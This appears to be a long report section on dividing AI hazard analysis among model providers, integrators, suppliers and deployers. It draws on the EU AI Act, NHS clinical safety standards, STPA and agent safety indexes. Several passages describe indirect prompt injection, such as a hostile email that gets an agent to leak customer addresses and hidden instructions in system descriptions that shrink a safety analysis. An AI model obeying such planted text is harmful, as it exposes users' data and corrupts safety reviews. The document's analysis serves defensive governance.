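The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail what a model provider should examine. Providers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones, whose capabilities could do large-scale harm in the EU. A run of wrong £60 refunds is far below that scale, so a provider could follow the chapter in full without recording that hazard.

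Even so, the chapter does not let providers look only at what a model can do. Appendix 1.3 lists sources of risk, starting with capabilities, such as long-term planning, and propensities, such as unreliable performance. It then lists 13 sources that lie mostly in the model's configuration and surroundings. They include:

- access to tools, including other AI systems
- the level of human oversight
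- the number of business users and end users, including the users of products built on the model
- the vulnerability of the environment that the model may affect
- interactions with other AI systems.

These are much the same conditions that make an adequate model hazardous at the retailer. A provider that follows the appendix should therefore consider mailboxes, payment tools and large populations in general.

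The provider has more difficulty learning about a particular combination. According to one of the chapter's recitals, the chapter concerns models "and not AI systems", though providers should consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A provider can foresee that shops will connect its model to payment systems, but not one courier's wording. Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". This limit is fair, since nobody can document what they don't know. But the retailer has no contract with the model provider, so even an honest description of the retailer's agent might include no more than the integrator's name.

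The rules on monitoring have a similar limit. Measure 3.5 requires a provider to monitor its model inside the products it offers or deploys itself. For other companies' products, the provider can rely on less direct methods, such as user feedback, incident forms, rewards for reporting flaws, and public forums. Providers must also make it easier for downstream companies and users to report serious incidents, which involve at least serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to another recital, the information that could explain such an incident is often dispersed, and may be lost or overwritten before the provider hears of it.

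Under the Code, a provider must send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model. Among other things, the report explains how the provider assumes customers will use the model and integrate it into AI systems. The integrator could check those assumptions better than almost anyone, but the Code does not guarantee that the integrator will see them. Providers have to publish a summary only where systemic risk makes that necessary, and the summary need only describe the results and safety measures at a high level. The provider must revise the full report if integrations change materially, but only after it becomes aware of the change, so an assumption on file with the AI Office could already be false at thousands of shops.

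### Analysing a part before its use is known

Car makers have a name for a part that engineers analyse before they know which vehicle will contain it. The automotive standard ISO 26262 calls it a "safety element out of context". McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain why this kind of analysis is difficult, using a flat electric motor on which one of them had advised. A car might have:

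- one motor for each of its four wheels
- one motor on the rear axle and one for each front wheel
- one motor on the rear axle alone
- one motor for each of the two rear wheels.

The same fault can affect these cars differently. A car with one motor loses its drive if that motor stops, but a car with a motor for each rear wheel may turn if one stops, because the other pushes on one side only. The motor's maker must analyse every arrangement it wants to permit, while the maker of a particular car has only one to consider. McDermid and colleagues conclude that dealing with this variety is more complex than analysing an actual design.

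Customers can set up a language model in far more ways than a motor. If they can connect or leave out each of ten tools, there are 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰) before anyone sets permissions or chooses the users. Most are probably harmless, but an analyst would need a reason to skip each group of them, and that reason would usually be an assumption of use.

McDermid and colleagues call the analysis of a model's general capabilities "upstream" safety and the analysis of a product in its setting "downstream" safety. Upstream teams rely mostly on tests and on experts who try to make the model misbehave. Downstream teams start from a hazard in a known setting and trace its possible causes. The difference affects how one interprets a test result. In traditional safety engineering, the target for dangerous failures might be one in a million operations or fewer, so a model that gives way to tens of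 percent of jailbreaks seems far from acceptable. McDermid and colleagues point out that it may still be acceptable, depending on the setting, but the model companies' frameworks mostly left the setting out.

The paper discussed frameworks from 2024, and practice has changed since then. OpenAI's mailbox test of its dots was much closer to downstream analysis, but OpenAI could run the test only because it had built the product.

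For other companies' products, McDermid and colleagues suggest turning upstream findings into prompts for downstream analysts. Model researchers know that performance can drop when conditions differ from those in training. An analyst of a self-driving car could then ask, for example, whether French and German road signs differ in size or meaning. The retailer's analysts could similarly turn the finding that the model guesses when text is unclear into a question about each of the courier's messages. They call part of this proposal speculative, and it would work only if the provider published its findings in a form the retailer could use.

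### The integrator and the tool supplier

The integrator knows the scaffolding, the connectors and the standing instructions, so it is well placed to see how the parts affect one another. Its customers may be able to learn much less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025, using 45 fields for each agent. Eight of those fields concerned safety, and 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries were empty.

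| Kind of agent | Safety fields | With no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business agents and agent builders | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Chat agents | 96 | 42 (44%) |

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23. According to the current website of the AI Agent Index (2025), only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Lead author Leon Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers concentrate on the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agents built on it.

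The researchers used only public sources and correspondence, and just four developers sent substantive comments, so a developer with an empty field may still keep an excellent private register. But a deployer without special access learns only what the developer publishes, so the counts are good evidence of how little most customers can check.

HubSpot's Breeze, one of the Index's case studies, is similar to the retailer's product. Businesses create agents by filling in templates, and HubSpot's software selects the underlying OpenAI model. HubSpot requires human approval of actions by default, but agents triggered automatically, such as by a change to a customer record, can run without it. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the business can fully see what the other contributed. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot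 inspect how the model behaves.

Agent builders also transfer controls to their customers. According to Staufer and colleagues, Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules, with little information on any built-in protection. If a builder's hazard analysis relies on such a module, the hazard is controlled only for customers who turn it on, and the Index does not show how many do.

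The choice of model can also create a hazard that neither party would notice. Nearly all the indexed agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A retailer might buy a second product to check its agent's refunds without knowing that both run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes. Each integrator knows which model its own product uses, but only the retailer knows that one product checks the other.

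The delivery company knows about a new message before anyone else, but it may not realise that it is part of an AI system. In its records, the integrator's connector looks like a customer account that checks on parcels every few minutes. Operators of websites that agents visit through a browser may know even less. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers that a website can verify, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

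### The deployer's register

The deployer knows its own data, limits and customers, and a published register can help it think of hazards. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) provides a thorough one. Its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework comes from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The framework is separate from IMDA's and is for the central teams that oversee AI within an organisation.

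The draft register has 46 risks, each with recommended controls. Every risk must originate from one element of the system, which can be a component (such as the model or a tool), a design feature (such as access controls), or a capability (such as making business transactions). The risk must also involve one of three kinds of failure: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The closed road fits this scheme poorly because nobody manipulated the agent and no tool malfunctioned. The retailer would have to record it as the agent's failure, and might then look for a better model instead of a clearer message.

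Some entries do describe relations between parts, including errors that spread from agent to agent and loops in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes. Another covers an agent that misinterprets an unfamiliar software interface, which is the closest to the closed road example. But no entry covers a combination of capabilities. Khoo and colleagues mention "combinatorial risks which arise from the interaction of two or more capabilities" only as an example of residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. They say these risks depend heavily on the particular system. The framework's 13 capabilities form 78 pairs, and a general register with an entry for every pair would be long and mostly useless. Leaving the pairs out is sensible, but it means the retailer has to identify for itself the combination of reading strangers' emails and searching company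 files.

The register also has no column for who should carry out each control, though it gives each one a level, from fundamental to best practice. Within one organisation, the central team could easily add a name, but this would be harder for a control that only a supplier can apply.

Deployers can also make assumptions of use, as a worked example by Khoo and colleagues shows. For an imaginary agent that searches the web and writes research reports, Khoo and colleagues start with 38 applicable risks and keep the 10 that exceed the organisation's thresholds for impact and likelihood. They drop poor alignment of the model partly because a person reads and verifies the reports, and drop corrupted memory partly because users are expected to check the results. Both judgements are reasonable for that agent. But if another department later fed the reports straight into a second agent, nobody would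 be checking them, and the analysis would already have excluded both risks.

Two of the recommended controls affect what providers and deployers can learn from each other. One is to obtain a legally binding agreement that the model provider will not log the organisation's data or train on it. The framework classes this as fundamental. It protects customers' privacy, but it also prevents the provider from searching customers' conversations for rare failures. Each deployer must log all the model's inputs and outputs itself, so the evidence is spread across thousands of separate logs. The other is to read the model's system card, the provider's published account of its tests. The framework classes this only as best practice, for high-risk systems, so a retailer could adopt every fundamental and standard control without reading what the provider has published about the model's weaknesses.

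### Analysing the whole system

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that can arise even when every part works as designed. It grew out of Leveson's work on accidents, and Leveson and John Thomas published a handbook for it in 2018. It has four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts decide where the system's boundary lies, which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to those losses. At the retailer, one loss is money paid to customers who are not owed it, and one hazard is that the agent refunds parcels that are still on their way.
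2. Model the control structure. The analysts draw who or what controls each part, with commands in one direction and feedback in the other. The retailer's staff set the agent's limits, the agent sends refund requests to the payment system, and the delivery company's messages are feedback about the parcel.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For every command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. A refund is unsafe if the parcel is only delayed.
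4. Identify loss scenarios. The analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about, including through misleading feedback. In one scenario, the courier adds a message and nobody updates the agent's instructions.

Analysts who knew all four companies' parts could probably find the closed road this way, or at least the general problem of an unclear message, before the first wrong refund. They would not have to assume anything was broken. But the diagram from step 2 limits what they can find. If the integrator's staff draw parcel status as a plain fact rather than as a message written by someone at another company, they have no reason in step 4 to ask who might change the wording.

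Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to draft STPA analyses of systems such as car brakes. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), they used the tool to analyse itself. The controllers in their diagram included the language model, the software that checks its output, the gate that blocks the release of faulty reports, and the engineer on call.

Claude Opus 4.8's analysis of the tool identified 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions. In one hazard, a description of the system to be analysed contains hidden instructions that narrow the analysis or make dangers look smaller. The tool's table summarises this as "DATA is processed as instruction". This is indirect prompt injection, and the analysis reached it from the question of how outside text could affect a safety report. It also passes the removal test, because a tool that accepted no outside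 descriptions would not have the hazard.

The result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the models' instructions included eight rules for AI safety tools, one of which required them to treat outside content as data and to raise this danger. The researchers also analysed a code-review assistant whose description did not mention prompt injection. The danger appeared in that analysis too, but the instructions included the same eight rules.

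Other tests suggest that the models were not just repeating the rules. Given the full instructions, two weaker models raised none of the eight topics for a braking system, an infusion pump or a drone. Without the rules, they still raised an average of 4.7 of the eight when they analysed the tool. That average does not show whether prompt injection was among the topics raised. The scores come from a keyword search, and no safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison.

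A test more relevant to divided knowledge used shorter and longer descriptions of the tool. A 66-word description left out the part that compares answers from several models, and the analysis then missed the hazard associated with that part. The retailer would have the same problem if it described its agent, however carefully, from the integrator's brochure.

Unlike the Singapore register, the tool must assign every safety constraint to a responsible controller, and all 156 constraints in the self-analysis had one. But a controller in STPA may be a piece of software. "The payment system shall reject a second refund on the same order" is a clear requirement, but it does not identify who must arrange it. Tetteh and colleagues controlled nearly everything in their diagram, whereas at the retailer, the integrator, the finance manager or both might have to make a change to meet the requirement.

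### What four companies could know

The table takes four hazards from the retailer's agent and lists what each company could learn from its own position, if it looked.

| Hazard | Model provider | Integrator | Delivery company | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds parcels held overnight by a closed road | The model tends to guess when a message is unclear | The agent can request refunds on the basis of courier messages | The new wording, its meaning and its start date | Refunds paid, and later which of those parcels arrived |
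| A hostile email gets the agent to reveal another customer's address | How often the model resists test attacks | The route from incoming email to order records to replies | Nothing, unless the hostile text comes through its own messages | The agent can open any order; the emails themselves |
| A customer learns next month's prices from a draft sale plan | The model repeats what retrieval supplies | The search does not check who is asking | Nothing | Which files are confidential, and that the agent can search them |
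| Agent tells a customer that a burning smell from a heater is only dust | The pattern across many companies' conversations, if it may read them | The same pattern across its own customers, if it keeps logs | Nothing | One odd conversation, and any later complaint or fire |

For the leaked sale plan, the retailer has nearly all the information it needs, but that information is divided among different managers. They could meet and write a complete entry, and a better analysis by the model provider would add little.

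The integrator could write most of the entry for the hostile email because it built the route the attack would use. It would only need the retailer to say how sensitive the records are. If this hazard is missing from the retailer's register, the most likely reason is a transferred control, such as advice in the manual to restrict which orders the agent can open.

No company could write a full entry for the closed road alone, because the delivery company knows what the message means, while the integrator and the retailer know that it can lead to a payment. A cautious integrator could still register the general hazard of acting on unfamiliar messages, and have the agent pass any wording it does not recognise to staff. This would control the hazard even if nobody at the integrator knew about the closed-road message.

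In the heater example, either the model provider or the retailer might exclude the hazard by assuming that customers will not rely on a chatbot for advice about fire. The customer did rely on it, and was the only person who could smell the heater.

### Whether a system card is a register entry

One could object that model providers have already registered the best-known of these hazards, since anyone can read about them. OpenAI's system cards report prompt injection test results to two decimal places, and the Singapore register lists prompt injection through websites, files and screens.

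These documents show that the companies know about prompt injection, so it can't be called unforeseen. But they describe a class of hazard, while a register entry concerns a particular system, as the shop's entry for its wet floor did. A published robustness figure is at most a starting point for estimating the likelihood. Somebody still has to record that strangers' emails reach an agent that can open every customer's order, decide how bad a leak would be, choose a control and name a person to maintain it.

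The objection is stronger when the provider also builds the product. OpenAI's account of its dots contains most of what a register entry would, including the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The Index found only four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that make the underlying models. A shop that buys an agent from an integrator may find a card for the model but none for the agent.

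A known hazard class can also be too general to serve as a warning. The Singapore register's entry on misinterpreted interfaces covers the closed road, but if the retailer copied that entry into its own register, its staff would still not know that the delivery company had a new message.

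## The English health service's two hazard logs

England's National Health Service (NHS) has a scheme for comparing hazard registers, which the retailer's four companies lacked. The scheme is older than today's language models. Under two national standards, the manufacturer of a digital product and the organisation that uses it keep separate hazard logs, and the manufacturer has to tell the organisation which controls it has left to them.

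### Two standards and a handover

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, GP practices and care providers that use them. Under each standard, the organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, keeps a hazard log and writes a clinical safety case. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to release. Both standards cover only harm to patients, not privacy, financial or legal risks.

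A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that each customer still has to make its own assessment, because DCB0160 concerns the product in that organisation's circumstances.

The clinical safety officer on each side must be a senior clinician who is registered with a professional body and trained in clinical risk management. Safehand, a consultancy that works with the standards, considers this role one of the standards' main strengths. Its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) argues that registered clinicians have something personal to lose when they approve the documents. That is true only if the professional body can stop them from practising. The General Medical Council can, but the standard's wording could admit a doctor who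 belonged only to the British Medical Association, which cannot.

Oskrochi and colleagues report that the training typically lasts 9 to 12 hours. The officer oversees the process, but "top management" has overall accountability for the systems an organisation deploys, so the officer does not own every hazard in the log.

The manufacturer transfers controls to the deployer through its safety case report. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains the procedure for NHS England. The report lists the risks the manufacturer identified, the controls it built into the product and any controls it is transferring. The deployer must then assess the transferred controls and put them in place. This gives deployers more information than ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, which lets a manufacturer keep its risk file private and disclose only the remaining risks,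 for instance in the manual.

The weak point is how the report reaches the deployer. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to "make available" each report. Safehand says that some manufacturers email every new version to their customers, but that with others a hospital may struggle to find out that a new release is coming, and must then ask for the revised report. It wants manufacturers either to share reports well before a release or to provide a permanent link to the latest one. Shahidipour writes that manufacturers must send the report, but still advises deployers to always request it.

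### One entry in both logs

Suppose a hospital's neurology clinic buys an AI note-taking tool. The tool records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a summary. It also suggests clinical codes, which label conditions in a standard form that other software can read. The tool's manufacturer built it around another company's language model.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that these tools could mistake a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis. A patient might say, "If it's epilepsy, I'll have to stop driving," and the draft note might list epilepsy as a diagnosis. The two entries below are invented for illustration, but user review, training and audits are all controls that NHS England recommends.

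| Field | Manufacturer's log (DCB0129) | Hospital's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Note gives a possible condition as a confirmed diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis enters the patient's record |
| Cause | Model loses the "if" in what the patient said | Clinician approves the note without spotting the error; the code is saved with it |
| Possible harm | Patient receives the wrong treatment | Another department changes the patient's medicines because of the code |
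| Controls | (a) Transcript appears beside the note; (b) nothing reaches the record without approval; (c) transferred: users check every diagnosis before approving | (a) Training in checking diagnoses; (b) monthly audit of notes against transcripts; (c) clinician confirms each new diagnosis code separately |
| Owner of controls | (a) and (b) Manufacturer's product manager; (c) hospital | (a) and (b) Head of clinic; (c) manager of the record system |
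| Status | Open: hospital has not confirmed (c) | Open: half the clinic's staff have had the training |

The misreading is a model defect, since it would probably occur in other products too. The hospital's connection to the patient record adds an integration hazard, because the code can reach staff and software that never had access to the conversation. Disconnecting the record would remove that hazard, but staff would again have to copy notes by hand and could introduce errors or put a note in the wrong record. This is partly why NHS England regards the connection as essential.

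The manufacturer could not have written the hospital's entry because it does not know which departments act on the codes, and the hospital could not easily have found out how often the tool omits an "if". Two logs let each side record what it knows, and the third control in the manufacturer's column becomes the first two in the hospital's.

That control depends on clinicians reading carefully, and NHS England lists overreliance on the tool as a risk. One reason to buy the tool is to save time. *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* cites a study sponsored by NHS England in which appointments were 8.2% shorter with AI note-taking. A clinic that fills the saved minutes with more patients will have less time to check notes. The monthly audit would show whether the checking works, and NHS England advises deployers to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently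 of the manufacturer.

Two hospitals could also score the same hazard differently. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that DCB0160 and DCB0129 hazard logs vary enormously in what organisations enter under headings such as "existing controls", which the standard does not define. Clinicians have long been expected to read their letters before signing them. One hospital might count this habit as an existing control for AI-drafted letters and start with a low risk score, while another might treat checking the AI's drafts as a new task and start with a high one.

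Indirect prompt injection fits the two logs less well. Some note-taking tools also take in text from health records, and NHS England's guidance warns that this kind of attack can extract personal data from language models. Because a leak is a privacy harm, the hospital would probably record that risk in its data protection assessment. If the same attack changed a patient's diagnosis, it would belong in the hazard log. The same weakness could appear in two documents that different staff maintain, or in neither if each group left it to the other.

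Hospitals have limited help with this. NHS England keeps a register of note-taking suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete. As of May 2026, it had told NHS organisations to adopt the tools "at pace", but example hazard logs and safety cases were still to come.

The tools are also likely to gain more powers. In July 2026, NHS England and the medicines and devices regulator sent a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, confirming that some tools that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters and suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. DCB0129 still applies to them. The two bodies expect later tools to order medicines and diagnostic tests. If the neurology clinic's tool could order medicines, the lost "if" could lead to a prescription, and both entries would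 need revising.

### How often both logs exist

In February and March 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. They asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many had a safety case report under each standard. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of these said how many tools they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product that ten hospitals use counts as ten deployments, since each hospital needs its own assessment.

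| Reports the organisation held | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and its own | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Its own only | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 deployments have no documented assurance by applying the 70.1% to all 14,747 deployments, including those at organisations that gave no details. The average organisation held both reports for 34.7% of its tools, twice the share across all deployments, so organisations with many tools tended to hold both reports for a smaller share of them.

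The two middle rows cover deployments where the handover was incomplete. In 746 deployments, the organisation had the manufacturer's report, including any transferred controls, but no safety case report of its own to show what it had done about those controls. In another 415, the organisation had done its own assessment of the product but had no report from the manufacturer, so it may not have known which controls the manufacturer was relying on it to apply.

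Thirteen organisations held both reports for every tool, and the largest of these had 50 tools. Twelve held the manufacturer's report for every tool, and three held their own report for every tool. These 15 organisations must be separate from the first 13, because otherwise both counts would include those 13.

Some organisations explained their gaps. One did not ask for the manufacturer's report when it bought software, because it expected suppliers to provide it by default, and it did not record whether they had. Another reviewed older systems only after a serious incident or when they were due for further development. Some applied the standards to fewer types of system than the definition covers, which may be why hospital and other provider trusts reported anywhere from three to 1,115 tools each. Others could not answer because they had no central register of clinical systems, and without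 one they could hardly know which hazard logs they lacked.

The study covers digital tools of every kind, so 17.3% is not an estimate for AI products. The organisations also reported on themselves. A tool with no report is not necessarily dangerous or unanalysed, since the manufacturer may have written a report that the hospital never obtained or filed. Having a report does not prove that a tool is safe, and Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the reports' quality. They mention safety cases that were barely adapted templates or copies from other organisations, so the share of deployments with two useful logs could be well below 17.3%.

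A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems that have run for many years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults in health software can stay hidden for years. In England's breast screening programme, an incompatibility between systems and the failure of a backup affected 122,000 women, and nine years passed before anyone discovered or acted on the problem. In record software from the company TPP, errors in matching clinical codes caused QRISK2, a heart-disease risk calculator, to give wrong results. Seven years passed before anyone discovered or acted on that fault, which affected at least 260,000 people. Both faults arose where systems met, so they closely resemble integration hazards. They show that years without known trouble are weak evidence of safety, though not that a second hazard log would have caught either fault.

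### The 2026 review

Oskrochi and colleagues describe the standards as legal requirements, and NHS England's own explainer calls compliance mandatory. But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that, until the standards are revised, health and care bodies must only "have regard to" them, meaning take them into account. A change in the law in July 2025, after the survey, replaced that duty with "must comply", and another in February 2026 allowed the duty to extend to IT providers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the standards. The missing reports therefore show that many organisations do not follow the scheme, but not necessarily that there were thousands of breaches of the law.

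NHS England held 11 focus groups for the review between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory, but found that they left out important subjects, including AI governance, complex interactions between systems, and ways for organisations to work together. The groups consistently judged the current ways of ensuring compliance insufficient.

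NHS England then held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It asked whether the standards should extend to integration with third-party systems, and to organisations' accountability for "risks that are transferable across systems". It also asked whether the guidance should cover AI. These are the right questions for integration hazards, but they were in an optional survey section on guidance and wider support. NHS England told respondents that changes to the requirements would probably come from answers to an earlier section, so the answers on integration may lead only to advice. It has promised a report on the responses but had not published one by early December 2026.

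### A company further up the chain

Both standards assume two main parties, a manufacturer and a health organisation. DCB0129 allows for a longer chain, since the recipient of a safety case report may be "another Manufacturer". But the standards define a health IT system as a product that provides electronic information for health and social care purposes. The provider of a general-purpose model could reasonably argue that it makes no such product, which would leave the note-taking tool's manufacturer to cover the model in its own log.

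An NHS example shows how three parties could divide the work. *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* concerns a guide for manufacturers who build interfaces to clinical decision support software. The guide has its own safety case and hazard log, but the assessment doesn't cover products built from it. The report makes the manufacturers responsible for clinical risk under DCB0129 and deploying organisations responsible under DCB0160. It is meant to inform the manufacturers' own analysis. A model provider could write a similar document for companies that build health products, but neither standard clearly requires one.

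If there is no such document, the clinic's entry could become outdated without anyone at the hospital knowing. A new version of the model might drop the "if" more or less often. NHS England advises hospitals to seek contract terms that let them check performance and deal with new risks when an AI model is updated. The hospital's contract is with the tool's manufacturer, which can tell the hospital about an update only if the model provider has announced it.

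## What law and contracts assign to each party

The NHS standards cover only health software in England. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems in every sector but reserves most of its safety duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. An agent that refunds lost kettles is not in this class.

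The Act's two main roles for AI systems are the provider, which is usually the integrator, and the deployer. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most agents.

Suppose the retailer opens a branch in Dublin that uses the same email agent. People who want warehouse jobs write to the same address as customers, and the branch manager tells the agent to rank the applicants.

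### When a deployer becomes the provider

That instruction probably makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, a deployer or other company takes on a provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
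- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Ranking applicants is a new purpose, even though the manager has not written any code, so the integrator stops being the provider of that particular system. The retailer must now manage the system's risks, document it and show that it complies with the Act, despite knowing little about how the product works.

Under the amended text, the integrator must still, where relevant, give the retailer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted access for testing. These duties are the Act's nearest equivalent to the safety case report that an NHS supplier prepares for hospitals. But the integrator has to disclose only the limitations it knows about. If its staff have noticed that the agent favours long emails over short ones, they must tell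 the retailer. They may not know how the agent treats job applications, because they never sold it for that.

The integrator can also opt out of the duty to help by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The article does not prescribe a form for this, so a sentence in the subscription terms might be enough. The retailer would then have all of a provider's duties but no right under this paragraph to the information it needs to meet them.

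A company that sells an email tool has a fair reason to opt out, since it has not agreed to support hiring software. A retailer that reads the terms will see that it should use something else. But the branch manager may never have read them, and the opt-out does not stop the agent from ranking applicants.

Under paragraph 4 of the article, the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. The parties may also list hazards and name an owner for each control, but the paragraph does not require them to.

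### The model provider's documents

The integrator has a separate right to information, whether or not its product is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare documents for companies that intend to build on them, and to keep the documents up to date. The documents must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include:

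- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the provider's rules on acceptable use
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software
- the instructions and tools that an integrator needs
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, where applicable.

The annex does not require test results or a list of known failures. Test results go in a separate set of documents that the provider must give to the authorities on request. A provider could therefore complete every item in the annex without mentioning that its model tends to guess when a message is unclear. The general duty to explain limitations arguably covers that weakness, but the provider has to judge which limitations matter to products it may never have seen.

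Providers of free and open-source models do not owe integrators these documents unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. An integrator that does not get the documents it is owed can complain through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel is for companies that provide an AI system built on the model. A retailer that only deploys such a system would have to persuade its integrator to complain.

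### Dates and missing guidance

Article 25, including its duty to pass on known failure modes, does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 25 is in section 3, so the new dates apply to it.

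The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The Commission's guidance is late too. In December 2025 it said it would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). No draft had appeared by early December 2026. A template from the same list, which helps some deployers assess effects on fundamental rights, is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

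In May, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. At least for classification, it wants companies to assess components in combination. Wesley Horion, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, points out that components that jointly influence a decision count as a single system. An integrator could not avoid the high-risk rules by using separate agents to read applications, score them and sort the scores.

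### How information travels along the chain

Paragraph 4 will be hard to apply to the Dublin branch because the retailer has a contract with the integrator but none with the model provider. Schnurr (2026) considers this situation in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, and compares two ways for information to reach the provider of a high-risk system.

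In a direct arrangement, every supplier deals with that provider, so the retailer would make one agreement with the integrator and another with the model provider. In a chain, each company deals only with its own suppliers, so the integrator would get the facts from the model provider and pass them to the retailer.

The wording of paragraph 4 suggests the direct arrangement, because it mentions only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system. Schnurr argues that this often cannot work, because a company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify, and the supplier may not know that anyone uses its product in a high-risk system.

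The number of agreements is another obstacle. Suppose 1,000 companies build hiring systems on the same agent platform, which relies on ten suppliers of models and data. If each company contracted directly with the platform and all ten suppliers, 11,000 agreements would be needed. A chain, in which each company contracts only with the platform and the platform contracts with its suppliers, would need 1,010.

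Schnurr therefore recommends a chain that follows existing contracts. The Act's introductory text gives this some support, because it mentions inputs that the provider itself has incorporated into the system. But Article 25 barely addresses what a model provider owes an integrator when the information is meant for someone further along the chain. That obligation would depend on their contract.

Companies in a chain can also fail to pass on information, because each has to recognise what will matter to the next. Suppose the model provider warns the integrator that a new version makes more mistakes with dates. Most of the integrator's customers use the agent for refunds, where a wrong date rarely matters, so the integrator leaves the warning out of its monthly update. In Dublin, the same mistake could make an applicant's work experience look three years shorter.

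Part of Schnurr's answer is to combine two ways of starting an exchange. A "push", where the supplier sends information unprompted, suits updates and newly discovered weaknesses that the recipient would not know to ask about. A "pull", where the recipient requests information, suits questions about its own circumstances or an incident. The delivery company's message "not delivered: closed" called for a push. The drawback of a push is that the supplier must maintain contact with every affected customer.

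Schnurr would also match the method to how sensitive the information is:

| Information | How to share it |
|---|---|
| General facts, such as a component's purpose and main functions | Publish them, with the version they apply to |
| Performance results, or facts about one customer's system | Exchange them privately, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary |
| Highly sensitive facts, such as security weaknesses | Give them to a regulator or a trusted third party that can check them |

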